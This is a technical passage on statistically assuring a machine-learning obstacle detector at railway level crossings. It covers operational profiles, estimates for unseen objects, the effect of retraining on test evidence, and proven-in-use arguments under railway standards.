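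Wiesbrock's main application is driverless trains. He starts with a structured list of what a train may meet, such as types of track, signals, weather and road vehicles, and attaches a probability to each. Some of these conditions depend on one another, so that, for example, fewer pedestrians are likely on a rainy day. Recording a probability for every combination would be unmanageable, so engineers enter the overall frequency of each condition and describe the main dependencies as simple functions. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations, and a tester can draw test cases from them at random.

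Combinatorial testing, a common method for conventional software, tries to cover as many combinations of conditions as possible with few tests. It is good at finding faults, but a miss rate calculated from it does not predict the miss rate in service, because it includes rare and common combinations about equally often.

For the crossing network, the profile has to describe demands, meaning obstructed closures, rather than all closures. If 3 per cent of all closures happen in snow at night, the share of obstructed closures that happen in those conditions may be lower because fewer people are about, or higher because cars get stuck. Weather records and the barrier log can supply the share for all closures, but only observations of objects on crossings can supply the share for obstructed ones.

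### Correcting for snow at night

Suppose a test of the illustrative network includes 3,000 obstructed closures, but only ten occur in snow at night because the winter is mild. The network misses one of those ten and one of the other 2,990. Its plain miss rate is two in 3,000, or one in 1,500, which is within the limit of one in 1,000.

In a normal year, 3 per cent of demands on this railway occur in snow at night. The corrected estimate gives each miss rate its proper weight:

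0.03 × 1/10 + 0.97 × 1/2,990 ≈ 0.0033

This is about one miss in 300, more than three times the limit. The network's miss rate in the test was misleadingly low because the test contained so little of the hardest condition.

Wiesbrock notes that reweighting also changes the statistical significance of the results, and here nearly all of the corrected estimate depends on ten events. Even if the network had detected all ten objects, the exact formula would still give an upper bound of 26 per cent for the miss rate in snow at night. That condition alone could then add 0.8 percentage points to the overall miss rate, eight times the limit.

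To keep the contribution from snow at night below half the limit, the railway has to show a miss rate below one in 60 in that condition, which takes about 180 detections without a miss. Collecting these from ordinary closures at a few crossings would take many years, but staff could collect them with staged objects over several snowy nights at different sites. Staged objects are most useful here because they measure the miss rate in one condition, while the profile supplies that condition's weight.

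A network can also perform acceptably on average but badly for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses one in 10¹⁰ light-skinned people and two in 10⁸ dark-skinned people, so if the groups are equally large, its average just about meets the limit. He argues that the detector should have to meet the limit for each group separately, which requires enough test cases from each.

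Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found that a real detector's performance differed greatly between conditions. They trained a current object detection network on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images, and counted how many of the people in the validation images it detected. The network detected 65 per cent of the 24,650 people across all conditions, and the same percentage of those by day in clear weather. It detected 58 per cent in rain at night and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

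These rates show how little a rare condition affects the average. The 22 people in fog make up less than a thousandth of the total, so the overall rate would have stayed at 65 per cent even if the network had missed all of them. The rates do not predict how a network would perform at a crossing, because they include people who appear small and distant.

### Why a full year may be necessary

With all 500 crossings, the railway could collect enough demands in four months. If those months were May to August, the test would include no snow, no fallen leaves and no low winter sun. Reweighting can't correct this, because there is no winter miss rate to multiply by the winter share. Wiesbrock's method also needs some test data for every condition that occurs with non-negligible probability.

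Clause 5.3.12 does not require a full year of testing, so the argument for one is that it covers more conditions. Some conditions occur only once a year, such as the sun setting directly behind a particular crossing during the evening rush hour, or harvest machinery on a farm road. The project can use staged objects to test in snow on any day when it snows, but it has to know in advance which conditions to stage. A full year also exposes the network to conditions that nobody thought to include in the plan.

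A year-long test covers only one winter, which is a small sample. Forty snowy nights may all come from two storms with the same wet, heavy snow. The project should compare its test year with long-term weather records and state which conditions were unusually rare. A year is also too short to show how a camera ages, so the project could fit some crossings with cameras that have already spent several years outdoors. Monitoring in service should cover changes in the surroundings after approval.

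A railway that can't wait for a year of testing can limit where and when it uses the machine-learning component. EPSF requires the safety demonstration to guarantee that a system is not used outside its stated scope. After a summer test, the scope might exclude snow and low sun, and a signaller would check the crossing in those conditions. The railway would need a dependable way to recognise these conditions, which may be easy for snow and harder for glare.

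### Estimating what the test never saw

No list of conditions is complete, and some objects will appear on a crossing for the first time after the tests have ended. The Good-Turing rule, which came out of the wartime codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives an estimate of how common such events will be. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n events, the share of future events that belong to unseen kinds is about

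N₁ / n

Removing one event from the record leaves no others of its kind only if that kind was seen once. This is true of N₁ of the n recorded events, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once. The next event should therefore be of a new kind with a probability of about N₁/n.

Suppose the 3,000 objects in the illustrative test include 30 kinds that appeared once each, such as a mobility scooter, a loose horse and a dropped mattress. The rule suggests that about 1 per cent of future objects will be of kinds not seen in the test, which is ten times the permitted miss rate of one in 1,000. The true share could easily be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent.

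Kläs and colleagues give a cautious way to include untested inputs in the calculation. They consider inputs outside the component's intended scope, such as French stop signs for a system tested on German roads, and assume that the component fails on all of them. If q is the share of such inputs and p is the upper limit from the test, the overall failure probability is at most

p(1 − q) + q

In one example, the target failure probability is 0.002 and q is 0.0005, so the test has to show a failure probability of no more than about 0.0015. An unseen kind of object at a crossing is within the scope, but a cautious assessor could also count it towards q. If q is 1 per cent, the total failure probability exceeds the limit of 0.1 per cent whatever the test shows.

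The assumption that the network misses every unseen kind of object is probably too harsh. A network that has learned to recognise an empty crossing may report "obstructed" for almost anything unusual, including a horse. However, if it missed one in ten of the unseen kinds, those misses alone would use up the whole limit. The supplier can measure how well the network detects unseen kinds by leaving several out of the training data and then staging them at the crossing. Alternatively, a second program can recognise unfamiliar inputs and hold the train. Kläs and colleagues recommend such programs but doubt that anyone can give a reliable figure for the more advanced ones, because nobody has a representative sample of inputs from outside the scope.

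The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely the project divides objects into kinds. If all vehicles count as one kind, there will be few single sightings, but if kinds are as narrow as "red tractor with an empty trailer", there will be hundreds. Wiesbrock's useful criterion is to keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all its members. The parties should agree on the list of kinds before the tests, because a supplier could otherwise lower the estimate by merging kinds afterwards.

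*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* describes a method that calculates groups of images that the network treats as equivalent obstacles, then draws real obstacle images at random from a large database until every group has appeared at least once. If a substantial number of images fit none of the groups, the developers extend the training data, retrain the network and start again.

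The expected number of draws comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set. For 100 equally common groups, it is about 520. A group that makes up one image in 3,000 takes 3,000 draws on average to appear once. The method therefore still needs very large samples to find rare groups, and it can only find groups that are in the database.

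### Models that combine the profile with robustness

A tested picture would be worth more if it also gave information about similar pictures. This depends on robustness, meaning how well the network keeps giving the right answer when an input changes slightly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine robustness with the operational profile. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability of a wrong answer as

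λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. The formula is the same weighted sum as in the snow example, but with much narrower conditions. The method estimates each Opᵢ from recorded data and each λᵢ by running the network on many slightly different inputs from the cell.

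Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a network that sorted artificial data points in a square into classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong, but its average error over all the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by the profile raised this average to 0.49 per cent, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. On a second data set, with sparser training data, the test error was 8 per cent and the weighted estimate was 0.83 per cent.

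Real images have far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in this smaller space and examined a random selection of cells. On two standard image collections, networks with ordinary training had a higher average error within the cells than on the test images. Slight changes to a picture therefore caused many new mistakes that an ordinary test would not have revealed.

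Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other objects, and to a small ground vehicle that reads traffic signs. For both, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust. Adversarial training improved the underwater network, but on the ground vehicle it reduced a standard measure of detection quality from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large may outweigh the gain in robustness.

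The method relies on strong assumptions. The recorded data must follow the operational profile, although developers often balance their data between classes. Many cells contain no recorded data, so their right answer is unknown. For each of these cells, the method runs the network on random inputs from the cell and treats its most common output as correct. If the crossing network consistently reported "clear" for a person under a grey blanket, the method would treat "clear" as the right answer and count every miss as a success. This may partly explain why the estimates for the artificial data are so much lower than the test errors. A crossing project could use the method to find fragile areas and choose staged tests, but would struggle to defend its result as evidence of a TFFR.

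Herd and colleagues (2026) use broader conditions that people can name and check, such as rain, strong wind and night. They keep a separate failure-rate estimate for each combination of conditions and update it with results from silent running or service. In a simulation with eight combinations and 5,000 events, the estimates settled close to the true rates, and those for rare combinations remained suitably uncertain. On the road images, weighting the separate estimates gave the same average for people as pooling all the data, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. Some conditions had little evidence, which pooling had hidden.

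The estimates depend on correct records of the conditions. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, the fog estimate looked noticeably better, because there were so few real fog results. Relying on a single weather station for a whole district could cause the same error at a crossing.

The profile is uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with this for groups of language models that work together, but its statistics would also suit a crossing. It uses a model that gives a range for the share of each condition. If mₖ of M recorded demands fall into condition k, the estimated share lies between

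mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight given to beliefs held before the data arrived, often 1 or 2. Suppose a year's record of 180 demands contains five in snow at night. With s at 2, the range is 2.7 to 3.8 per cent, and chance variation in the weather widens it further. A cautious safety case would use a figure at or above the upper end for any condition in which the network performs badly.

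All of these methods need enough events in each condition. Seven conditions with four values each would produce 16,384 combinations, and 3,000 demands would leave most of them empty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest arranging the conditions in a hierarchy. For the crossing network, the project could merge dry days in spring and summer, where it expects similar miss rates, and keep snow at night, fog and low sun separate.

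## Errors and model changes during the test period

A network under test will probably miss something eventually. Because it is frozen, it will miss the same picture every time, and probably similar ones. Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may commission a safety-critical system known to react wrongly to certain data. They consider three answers: tolerate the errors, exclude the affected data and similar data, or require error-free validation. They lean towards tolerating errors, because requiring error-free validation gives no guidance on errors that appear later, in the test period or in service. This requirement would also reward suppliers for choosing easy validation pictures.

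Suppose that on a wet evening the example network outputs "clear" while a woman in a grey raincoat stands in front of a concrete wall at a crossing. Staff restage the scene with other people, and the network fails to detect about half of them. The railway can accept the error, exclude these conditions, add a safeguard or change the network.

### Living with a known error

An accepted error counts against the network's share of the TFFR. Braband and Schäbe (2020) explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that this requires a good calculation of the error probability, and that simply counting errors is not enough because some matter more than others.

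An average miss rate can also hide where the misses happen. Suppose one in ten objects at this crossing is a person in front of the wall in similar light, and the network misses half of them. Its miss rate there is then one in 20. Averaged over the 500 illustrative crossings, this adds only one in 10,000, a tenth of the railway's limit. But this crossing would have a missed object every 400 days, while the limit allows one every 20,000 days. Accepting the error is easier to defend if staff cannot reproduce it and it is rare at every site.

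Excluding the conditions would return the affected closures to a signaller, but the railway would need a way to identify those closures without the network. It could not exclude "people in grey coats", because applying that rule would require a system that could recognise them, and such a system would not need the rule. It could exclude "rain after sunset" using a rain gauge and a clock, though this is much broader than the fault. If those conditions covered 4 per cent of closures, signallers would have to check four closures a day at each crossing, or 2,000 a day across the railway. Excluding only the crossing with the wall would require fewer checks, provided that no other crossing has a similar background.

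An external safeguard leaves the network unchanged. A radar that can also hold the train might detect the woman whatever she wears. A later section covers such independent checks. Painting the wall yellow might also work, but staff would then have to repeat the staged tests there because the new background could cause new errors.

The duty holder could also lower the network's decision threshold. Any object that passed the old threshold also passes a lower one, so the network keeps every detection it would have made before. But a lower threshold also causes more false alarms, which engineers can count by applying the new threshold to the recorded scores.

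### What counts as a similar input

To accept or exclude an error, the railway needs to know how many other inputs it affects. Braband and Schäbe give a deliberately simple example in which this is easy. A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement, which follows a normal distribution in each group. It classifies an object as "right" if the measurement is above a threshold z. The probability that it misclassifies a right object is

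β = Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the right group, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With illustrative values of m = 6 and σ = 1, a threshold of 3 gives an error rate of 0.13 per cent. If training on a small sample puts the threshold at 3.5, the rate rises to 0.62 per cent. The engineer also knows exactly which objects the system gets wrong: the right ones that measure 3.5 or less.

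Two camera pictures that are close numerically may have different correct answers. One measure of the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel brightness. For a grey-scale picture of a crossing with 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, making every pixel 5 units brighter gives a distance of √(1,000,000 × 5²) = 5,000. Removing a distant person who covers 600 pixels, each 100 units different from the background, gives a distance of only √(600 × 100²) ≈ 2,450. By this measure, the picture with the person is closer to a picture of the empty crossing than to a slightly brighter copy of itself.

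Engineers could instead compare the values that the network calculates internally for each picture. But if the network missed the woman, those values may be close to the ones for an empty crossing, so the comparison may be least reliable when the network has missed someone, which is when it matters most.

Staff who describe an error in words may identify the wrong cause. They may notice the coat and the rain, but the network may have reacted to a reflection on the road. They can investigate by changing one thing at a time, for example by restaging the scene with a red coat or on a dry road. Even then, Braband and Schäbe note that a misclassified point may be an isolated outlier or belong to a group of misclassified neighbours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list robustness and the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is designed, among the areas that still need research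 before railways can use AI where trust is essential.

### What retraining does to the evidence

If the network misses a person in a grey coat, the supplier may add pictures of people in grey coats, retrain the network and release version 1.1. Retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses for every picture, so its answers may change even for pictures that have nothing to do with coats. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a paper on robots, cites earlier work showing that such entanglement makes the effects of retraining hard to bound. If version 1.0 detected 2,000 objects before the miss, those detections are evidence only about version 1.0.

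*Alteron* (2026) describes tests of successive versions of text classifiers on a fixed set of examples and on slightly altered copies. In some cases, retraining made the classifier more accurate on the original examples but less reliable on the altered ones. Quantization, which stores the parameters with less precision, caused only one flagged deterioration. A crossing network could also improve on clean pictures but get worse in rain.

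*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that an overall improvement can also hide new errors on cases that the previous version handled correctly. Suppose both versions are tested on 10,000 objects that the supplier did not use to train either version, and version 1.0 misses 10 while version 1.1 misses 6. Version 1.1 detects 8 of the objects that version 1.0 missed, but misses 4 that version 1.0 detected. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that detected any of these 12 objects, and version 1.1 would do better on at least 8 of them about 19 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent drop in misses is therefore only weak evidence of improvement.

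### Restarting, replaying and repeating tests

The strictest approach is to restart the count for every version. IEC 61508 is similarly strict, accepting service experience only from an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). At the illustrative crossings, version 1.1 would need 2,995 detections of its own without a miss, which would take about four months across all 500 sites.

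A supplier that submits one version after another gets extra chances to pass, just as it would by repeating tests of a single version. If five versions are all exactly at the limit, testing each at 99 per cent confidence keeps the chance that any of them passes just under 5 per cent. Each test then takes 4,603 demands.

Replaying recorded data is much quicker. At a tenth of a second per closure, a computer could run version 1.1 on a year's worth of closures under the test plan (365,000) in about ten hours. If the recordings come from silent running, this is almost as good as having installed version 1.1 from the start, because the outputs did not affect events, whereas false alarms in live use can. For recordings from either silent running or live use, the replay is a fair test only if the supplier did not use them to make or choose the new version.

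Under BAV's guideline, a project that has to change the equipment during the tests must examine whether to repeat all or part of them. For conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. In a neural network, they cannot trace a changed parameter to one kind of object, but they can separate evidence about the network from evidence about the rest of the system. The table shows how this might work at the illustrative crossing.

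| Change | Evidence to keep | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained parameters | Camera aim, wiring, reaction of the control program | Missed objects, false alarms and response time |
| Lower threshold | Record of detected objects | False alarms, recalculated from recorded scores |
| Quantized parameters | Camera aim, wiring, reaction of the control program | Replay of all recordings, followed by new field tests if outputs change |
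| Different camera | Reaction of the control program | All tests that depend on the pictures |
| Repair to the recorder | Results from complete recordings | Trial of the recorder |

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording which checks apply to which component versions, and marking the dependent checks as out of date when a version changes. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) presents a formal method for determining which evidence remains usable after a change, and then whether the claims based on it are still supported. Such a method can show that a claim has lost its support, but engineers still have to judge whether old evidence applies to a retrained network.

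### Training on the test recordings

Recordings of missed objects are useful to a supplier because they show what the training data lacked. Suppose the ten test crossings record 180 objects in a year, and version 1.0 misses three. The supplier adds all 180 to the training data, retrains the network and replays the recordings. Version 1.1 detects every object. A program that only stored the 180 pictures with their correct answers would do equally well, so the result does not show how the network will handle new objects. Braband and Schäbe's rule against using validation data for training excludes this kind of evidence.

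The problem is easier to overlook if the supplier trains on only the three missed objects and counts the other 177 as a test. Suppose it produces 20 candidate versions, each with a true miss rate of one in 100, ten times the limit, and selects the one that does best on the 177 recordings. Each candidate has a 17 per cent chance of detecting all 177 objects. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 98 per cent. That score is misleading because the supplier used the recordings to choose the version, even though it did not train on them.

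A project can avoid both problems by dividing the crossings into two groups before testing begins. Developers may train on recordings from the first group, but only the labellers and the assessor see recordings from the second. Dividing by crossing matters because two pictures of the same person in front of the same wall are almost copies. The *Alteron* team stored its fixed test set with a hash, a kind of checksum, which lets others confirm that the set did not change between versions.

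If the network misses an object in the sealed group, the assessor can either describe the scene so that the developers can stage similar ones, or release the recordings from that crossing and remove them from the count. Sealing half the crossings roughly doubles the time needed to collect a given number of test demands. The plan should also limit how often the supplier receives results from the sealed group, because each result helps it choose between versions.

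### Carrying evidence over to a better version

Salako and colleagues consider it too strict to discard all experience with an earlier version. They argue that a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record remains relevant. It is difficult to decide how much weight to give that record.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study a replacement that an assessor believes to be better. Let a be the assessor's probability that the old system's failure probability exceeds p, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. If c is greater than a, the cautious estimate of the probability that the new system will fail on its first demand is

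1 − (c − a)(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, a = 1 per cent and c = 90 per cent, this is 11 per cent. The estimate is high because the calculation uses the worst case wherever the assessor has doubts. Ten demands without failure reduce the estimate to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. With these beliefs alone, no amount of testing can bring it below 0.1 per cent, the limit claimed for the old system.

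For comparison, an assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely would estimate the probability as 1/(n + 2) after n demands without failure, which is 8 per cent after ten demands and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. That starting point is less cautious, but these figures suggest that the old record helps most early in the new test.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the probabilities supported by the old system's record as the starting point for the new system is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The change may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the test. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 10,000 demands without failure is about one failure in 7,200 demands, while reusing the old probabilities gives about one in 12,100.

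Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, discuss how, under some assumptions about improvement, more good experience with the old version eventually reduces confidence in the new one. This happens because a new version can more easily be worse than the old one if the old one is exceptionally good.

This effect disappears if the assessor can argue that the new version is probably at least as good as the old one, however good the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. One example is adding an independent safety monitor, because the combined system should fail only on demands that the old system also failed. Lowering the network's threshold also meets this condition for missed objects.

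Let φ be the confidence in such an improvement, r the required limit on the failure probability, and e a stricter limit that the developers have a good chance of meeting. After a very long failure-free record for the old version and n failure-free demands for the new one, the cautious confidence that the new version meets r is

φ(1 − e)ⁿ / [φ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

With illustrative values of φ = 90 per cent, e = one in 10,000 and r = one in 1,000, about 830 new demands give 95 per cent confidence. Without using the old record, reaching the same confidence would take 2,995 demands.

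A supplier would find it hard to claim this benefit for a retrained network, because the network may miss objects that the old version detected. The formula also assumes that the old version had no failures, but suppliers often retrain during a test period because the old version missed something. A supplier could estimate φ from its own history by counting how many retrained versions did worse than their predecessors on sealed recordings. Without such a history, restarting the count is easier to defend.

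### A process for continuous development

In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues expect suppliers to keep updating railway models throughout a product's life. They work at Siemens and Siemens Mobility, and designed their MLOps process in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. MLOps combines the development and operation of machine-learning models, with frequent releases based on experience in service. By contrast, railways usually update conventional safety software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes long.

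Zeller and colleagues give three reasons for updating a model: anomalies found in service, changes in the operating environment, and new legal requirements, such as additional mandatory test cases. The main steps of their process are as follows:

1. Engineers define the operating conditions, analyse hazards and design the system.
2. Developers prepare the data, train the model and test it on its own.
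3. Engineers combine the model with conventional software, then test the result in simulation and on the intended hardware.
4. The team runs field tests, first in shadow mode, which resembles silent running, and then in an operative mode in which the new version controls the train.
5. Independent assessors examine the safety case, which contains evidence from the earlier steps.
6. The train enters service, where monitoring looks for unsafe behaviour and unfamiliar situations and collects data for the next version.

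Each updated version must pass an independent assessment before release, whichever of the three reasons prompted the update. Automation can speed up much of the training and simulation, but the length of field tests still depends on how often demands occur. If each restarted count takes four months, the illustrative railway could complete at most three such tests a year. Zeller and colleagues list reusing earlier results to assess a changed system as an open challenge.

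Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues published a journal version, *Toward a safe MLOps process for the continuous development and safety assurance*, in February 2024. A larger team published *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* that September. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses a related method to turn known weaknesses of AI into verifiable requirements for a component that marks the track in camera images. A final report from one part of the project, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describes a platform for reproducibly evaluating AI models for driverless regional trains.

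How to treat evidence gathered before a model change remains unresolved. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims that compare each version with the previous one, supported by regression tests and dated records. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists principled rules for updating evidence as future work. For now, a railway that wants to retrain its model during the test period should agree with the assessor beforehand which results will still count.

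## Operational experience as evidence of reliability

Evidence about a network can come from before the test period. Suppose another railway has used the illustrative crossing network, with the same frozen parameters, at 500 crossings for three years, and its staff know of no dangerous failure. In that time the network faced about 27,000 demands, nine times the 2,995 that a failure-free test requires. The supplier would like this record to replace some or all of the tests.

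Engineers call an argument from operational experience "proven in use". According to Schäbe and Braband, it typically arises when someone wants to use an off-the-shelf product for a safety purpose, when a product is certified under a different standard, or when a product must meet a higher safety integrity level (SIL) than the one it was certified for.

### How service history differs from a test period

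| | Test period | Service history |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The parties fix sites, length and pass criteria in advance | Someone assembles the record afterwards from what operators kept |
| Timing | Before the system takes full responsibility for safety | Usually after approval, perhaps for a different use |
| Supervision | Silent running, or live use with extra precautions | Normal operation, usually without a second check |
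| Detecting failures | Reference sensors, labellers and staged objects | Accident reports, complaints and maintenance logs |
| Version | One frozen model with recorded checksums | Often several versions, cameras and settings |
| Environment | Sites chosen on the railway that will use the system | Wherever earlier customers installed it |

Service history can have advantages because it may cover several winters, ageing cameras and hundreds of sites, and it includes how road users behave when no test staff are nearby to make them more careful.

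The main statistical weakness of operational experience is that suppliers can select it in hindsight. They propose proven-in-use arguments for products that have done well, and they can choose where the record starts. If a neural network missed an object in March and the analyst counts from April, the record omits that failure and can make a poor network look reliable. The analyst should therefore include the full record of every unit at every customer from the day of installation.

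Undetected failures also weaken this evidence. Suppose staff on the other railway learn of only one missed object in 50, because most people walk off the crossing before the train arrives. If the network's true miss rate were one in 500, twice the illustrative limit of one in 1,000, it would have missed about 55 objects in three years. Staff would expect to hear of about one, and they would have about a one in three chance of hearing of none. Supporting the limit at 95 per cent confidence would require about 150,000 demands without a reported miss, which would take 16 years at 500 crossings.

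Braband and Schäbe write that if a frozen system has gone through statistical and representative testing for long enough, an approach equivalent to proven in use becomes possible. For details they refer to *Proven in Use for Software*, a 2018 handbook chapter by Braband, Gall and Schäbe on assigning a SIL from statistics.

Service experience can reasonably be treated as equivalent to testing because n correct decisions support a limit of 3/n wherever they were made. However, not every service record is as good as a test, because a planned test can be designed to meet conditions that a service record may meet only by chance. Even with an excellent service record, EN 50129 requires a project to complete its safety qualification tests before the system takes full responsibility for safety. Such a record could shorten the tests, though, because the parties justify their length partly by novelty,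 and a network with three years of well-documented service is less novel.

### The conditions for a proven-in-use argument

Schäbe and Braband treat a program as a fixed rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an output. Some sequences produce wrong outputs, and chance events in the environment determine when those sequences occur. If each error is rare and independent of the others, and the environment stays statistically the same, the failures together approximate a Poisson process. The formulas for test length are based on this constant-rate model.

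A frozen network can reasonably be treated as a fixed rule, but an error that is rare across the railway may be common at one crossing.

From this model, Schäbe and Braband derive requirements for the record. The units must be similar and operate in similar environments typical of the intended use. A bug fix usually creates a different component. All failures must be observable and recorded, as must all periods of use, including times when a unit was out of service. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts proven in use as a possible route for learned components, but notes that the software binary and the processor chip must be identical.

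The exposure must also be relevant to the function. A note in NEN's text of EN 50129 gives the example of a self-test routine that looks for hardware faults. If the hardware never breaks down, years of operation do not test whether the routine can find a fault. Similarly, closures with nothing on the crossing do not test whether a crossing network can detect something there.

The table shows how these conditions apply to the illustrative network when a second railway wants to use it on a different kind of line or with a different camera.

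| Condition | Moved to another line | Fitted with another camera |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | Met if the parameters, program, threshold and processor all match | Not met for the complete function, even if the parameters match |
| Comparable use | Doubtful until the railway compares backgrounds, lighting, weather and road users | Not met without further evidence, because the same scene produces different pixel values |
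| Reliable failure reporting | Depends on the first railway's records | Depends on the first railway's records |
| Enough independent exposure | Only demands in conditions like those on the new line count fully | Demands with the old camera count only if the railway can show that the change makes no difference |

Moving equipment to another line can invalidate much of its record, even if the equipment is unchanged. Suppose 2 per cent of the first railway's demands occurred at unlit crossings at night. The three-year record would then contain only about 550 such demands, enough to support a limit of one miss in about 180 even if staff had detected every failure. If 40 per cent of demands on the new line occur in those conditions, misses there could add up to 0.22 per cent to the overall miss rate, more than twice the limit for all conditions together.

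Schäbe and Braband use the Ariane rockets to illustrate the danger of relying on operational experience. Ariane 5 reused the inertial reference system of Ariane 4, which measured the rocket's position and velocity. A qualitative proven-in-use argument had reduced testing and validation. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, and in June 1996 a value in the software became too large to convert. The developers had left it unprotected because they thought it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot misread their diagnostic data as flight data.

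The record was also short. Schäbe and Braband assume that the component worked correctly in all 116 Ariane 4 missions, for about an hour each. By the 3/n rule, those hours support only an upper bound of about 0.026 failures per hour, which is 2,600 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

To test a new camera, the second railway could mount it beside the old one and run the same network on both. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new camera causes the network to miss at most one additional object in 1,000, the network would have to detect with the new camera all of 2,995 objects it detected with the old one. A fresh test requires the same number of objects, but the comparison costs less per object because the old camera's "obstructed" output identifies most of the relevant closures without a labeller.

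A supplier that has released many versions may cite a trend across them instead of the record of one version. Zhao and colleagues examined this idea using 51 months of public data from Waymo, which tests self-driving cars. The data included 528 disengagements, in which control passed to the human driver. The team fitted several models of software improvement, checked the models' past forecasts and corrected them for bias. At the end of the period, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

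Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for showing that serious failures are very rare. The latest change may have broken the trend and greatly increased the failure rate, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

### What the rules allow

In the 2018 edition of EN 50129, the rules on pre-existing items cover complex products that the supplier did not develop for the current project or under the standard. Products developed in compliance with an earlier edition need no additional demonstration. According to NEN's text, demonstrating the safety of other products could be particularly onerous, but reuse can still be efficient in two cases.

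One case is a complete system that performs a safety function and was developed under another safety standard. The project has to trace the existing evidence and close any gaps. At SIL 1 and above, an independent assessor must confirm that this was enough.

The other is equipment that performs only part of a safety function, such as a camera with a built-in network. The project must know its functions, interfaces, constraints, failure rate and conditions of use. For each dangerous failure mode, it then has three options:

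- show that the failure cannot credibly occur
- provide a complete safety demonstration for the required SIL
- have something outside the equipment counteract the failure and force a safe state in time

A good service history can help to establish the failure rate but not, by itself, what happens when the network reports an obstructed crossing as clear, so it is not one of the options. The first option is unrealistic for a neural network, and the second brings back the problem the supplier hoped to avoid. The third requires an independent check, which the next section covers.

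The project also needs a strategy for product changes, such as disabling automatic software updates. This is particularly important for a learned component, because a supplier could remotely update the parameters at every crossing overnight, and the old operating record would no longer be relevant.

EN 50129 applies the phrase "tool proven in use" only to tools that engineers use away from the running system, such as a program that prepares configuration data for each crossing. Someone must confirm and periodically check that the tool suits its purpose, and the tool must have a documented history of successful use that lists anomalies and successive versions. This evidence can be qualitative. The provision does not cover the crossing network, which makes decisions during operation. It also excludes software development tools, so a program that trains networks would probably come under the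 software standard.

The Swiss Federal Office of Transport (BAV) accepts *Praxisbewährung*, or proof through practical use, as a sufficient basis for safety evidence if others can retrace the evidence. In BAV's guideline, the term applies to products that an infrastructure manager already uses and that have "grandfather rights", which allow them to stay in use because of their history.

A product's operating history affects how much new evidence a Swiss project needs. A standard project may use only products that comply with current regulations and either have a type approval, are already in use at the same infrastructure manager, or are in use at another one with comparable infrastructure and operating conditions. The guideline covers safety qualification tests in its part on development projects, so a second Swiss railway might be able to adopt an approved crossing network without a new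 test period if it had a convincing comparison of the two railways. A new function, a new interface or a changed purpose counts as development, and a different camera could well introduce one of these.

Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 also allows comparison with a reference system, meaning a similar system that has proved safe in the same conditions. The first learned component for a given task has no such reference, but once it has a railway's approval and a sound record, it could become the reference for the next one.

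A railway might also use the record of an existing radar detector, which performs the same task, to set the level of safety the neural network has to match. The railway would still have to measure the neural network's own misses and false alarms to show that it meets that level, because radar and cameras fail in different conditions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A service record that fails one of the conditions may still be useful evidence. An assessor can include it in the prior of a Bayesian analysis, but a complete prior requires far more detail than the assessor can usually justify. When a test has few or no failures, the details assumed without justification can strongly affect the result.

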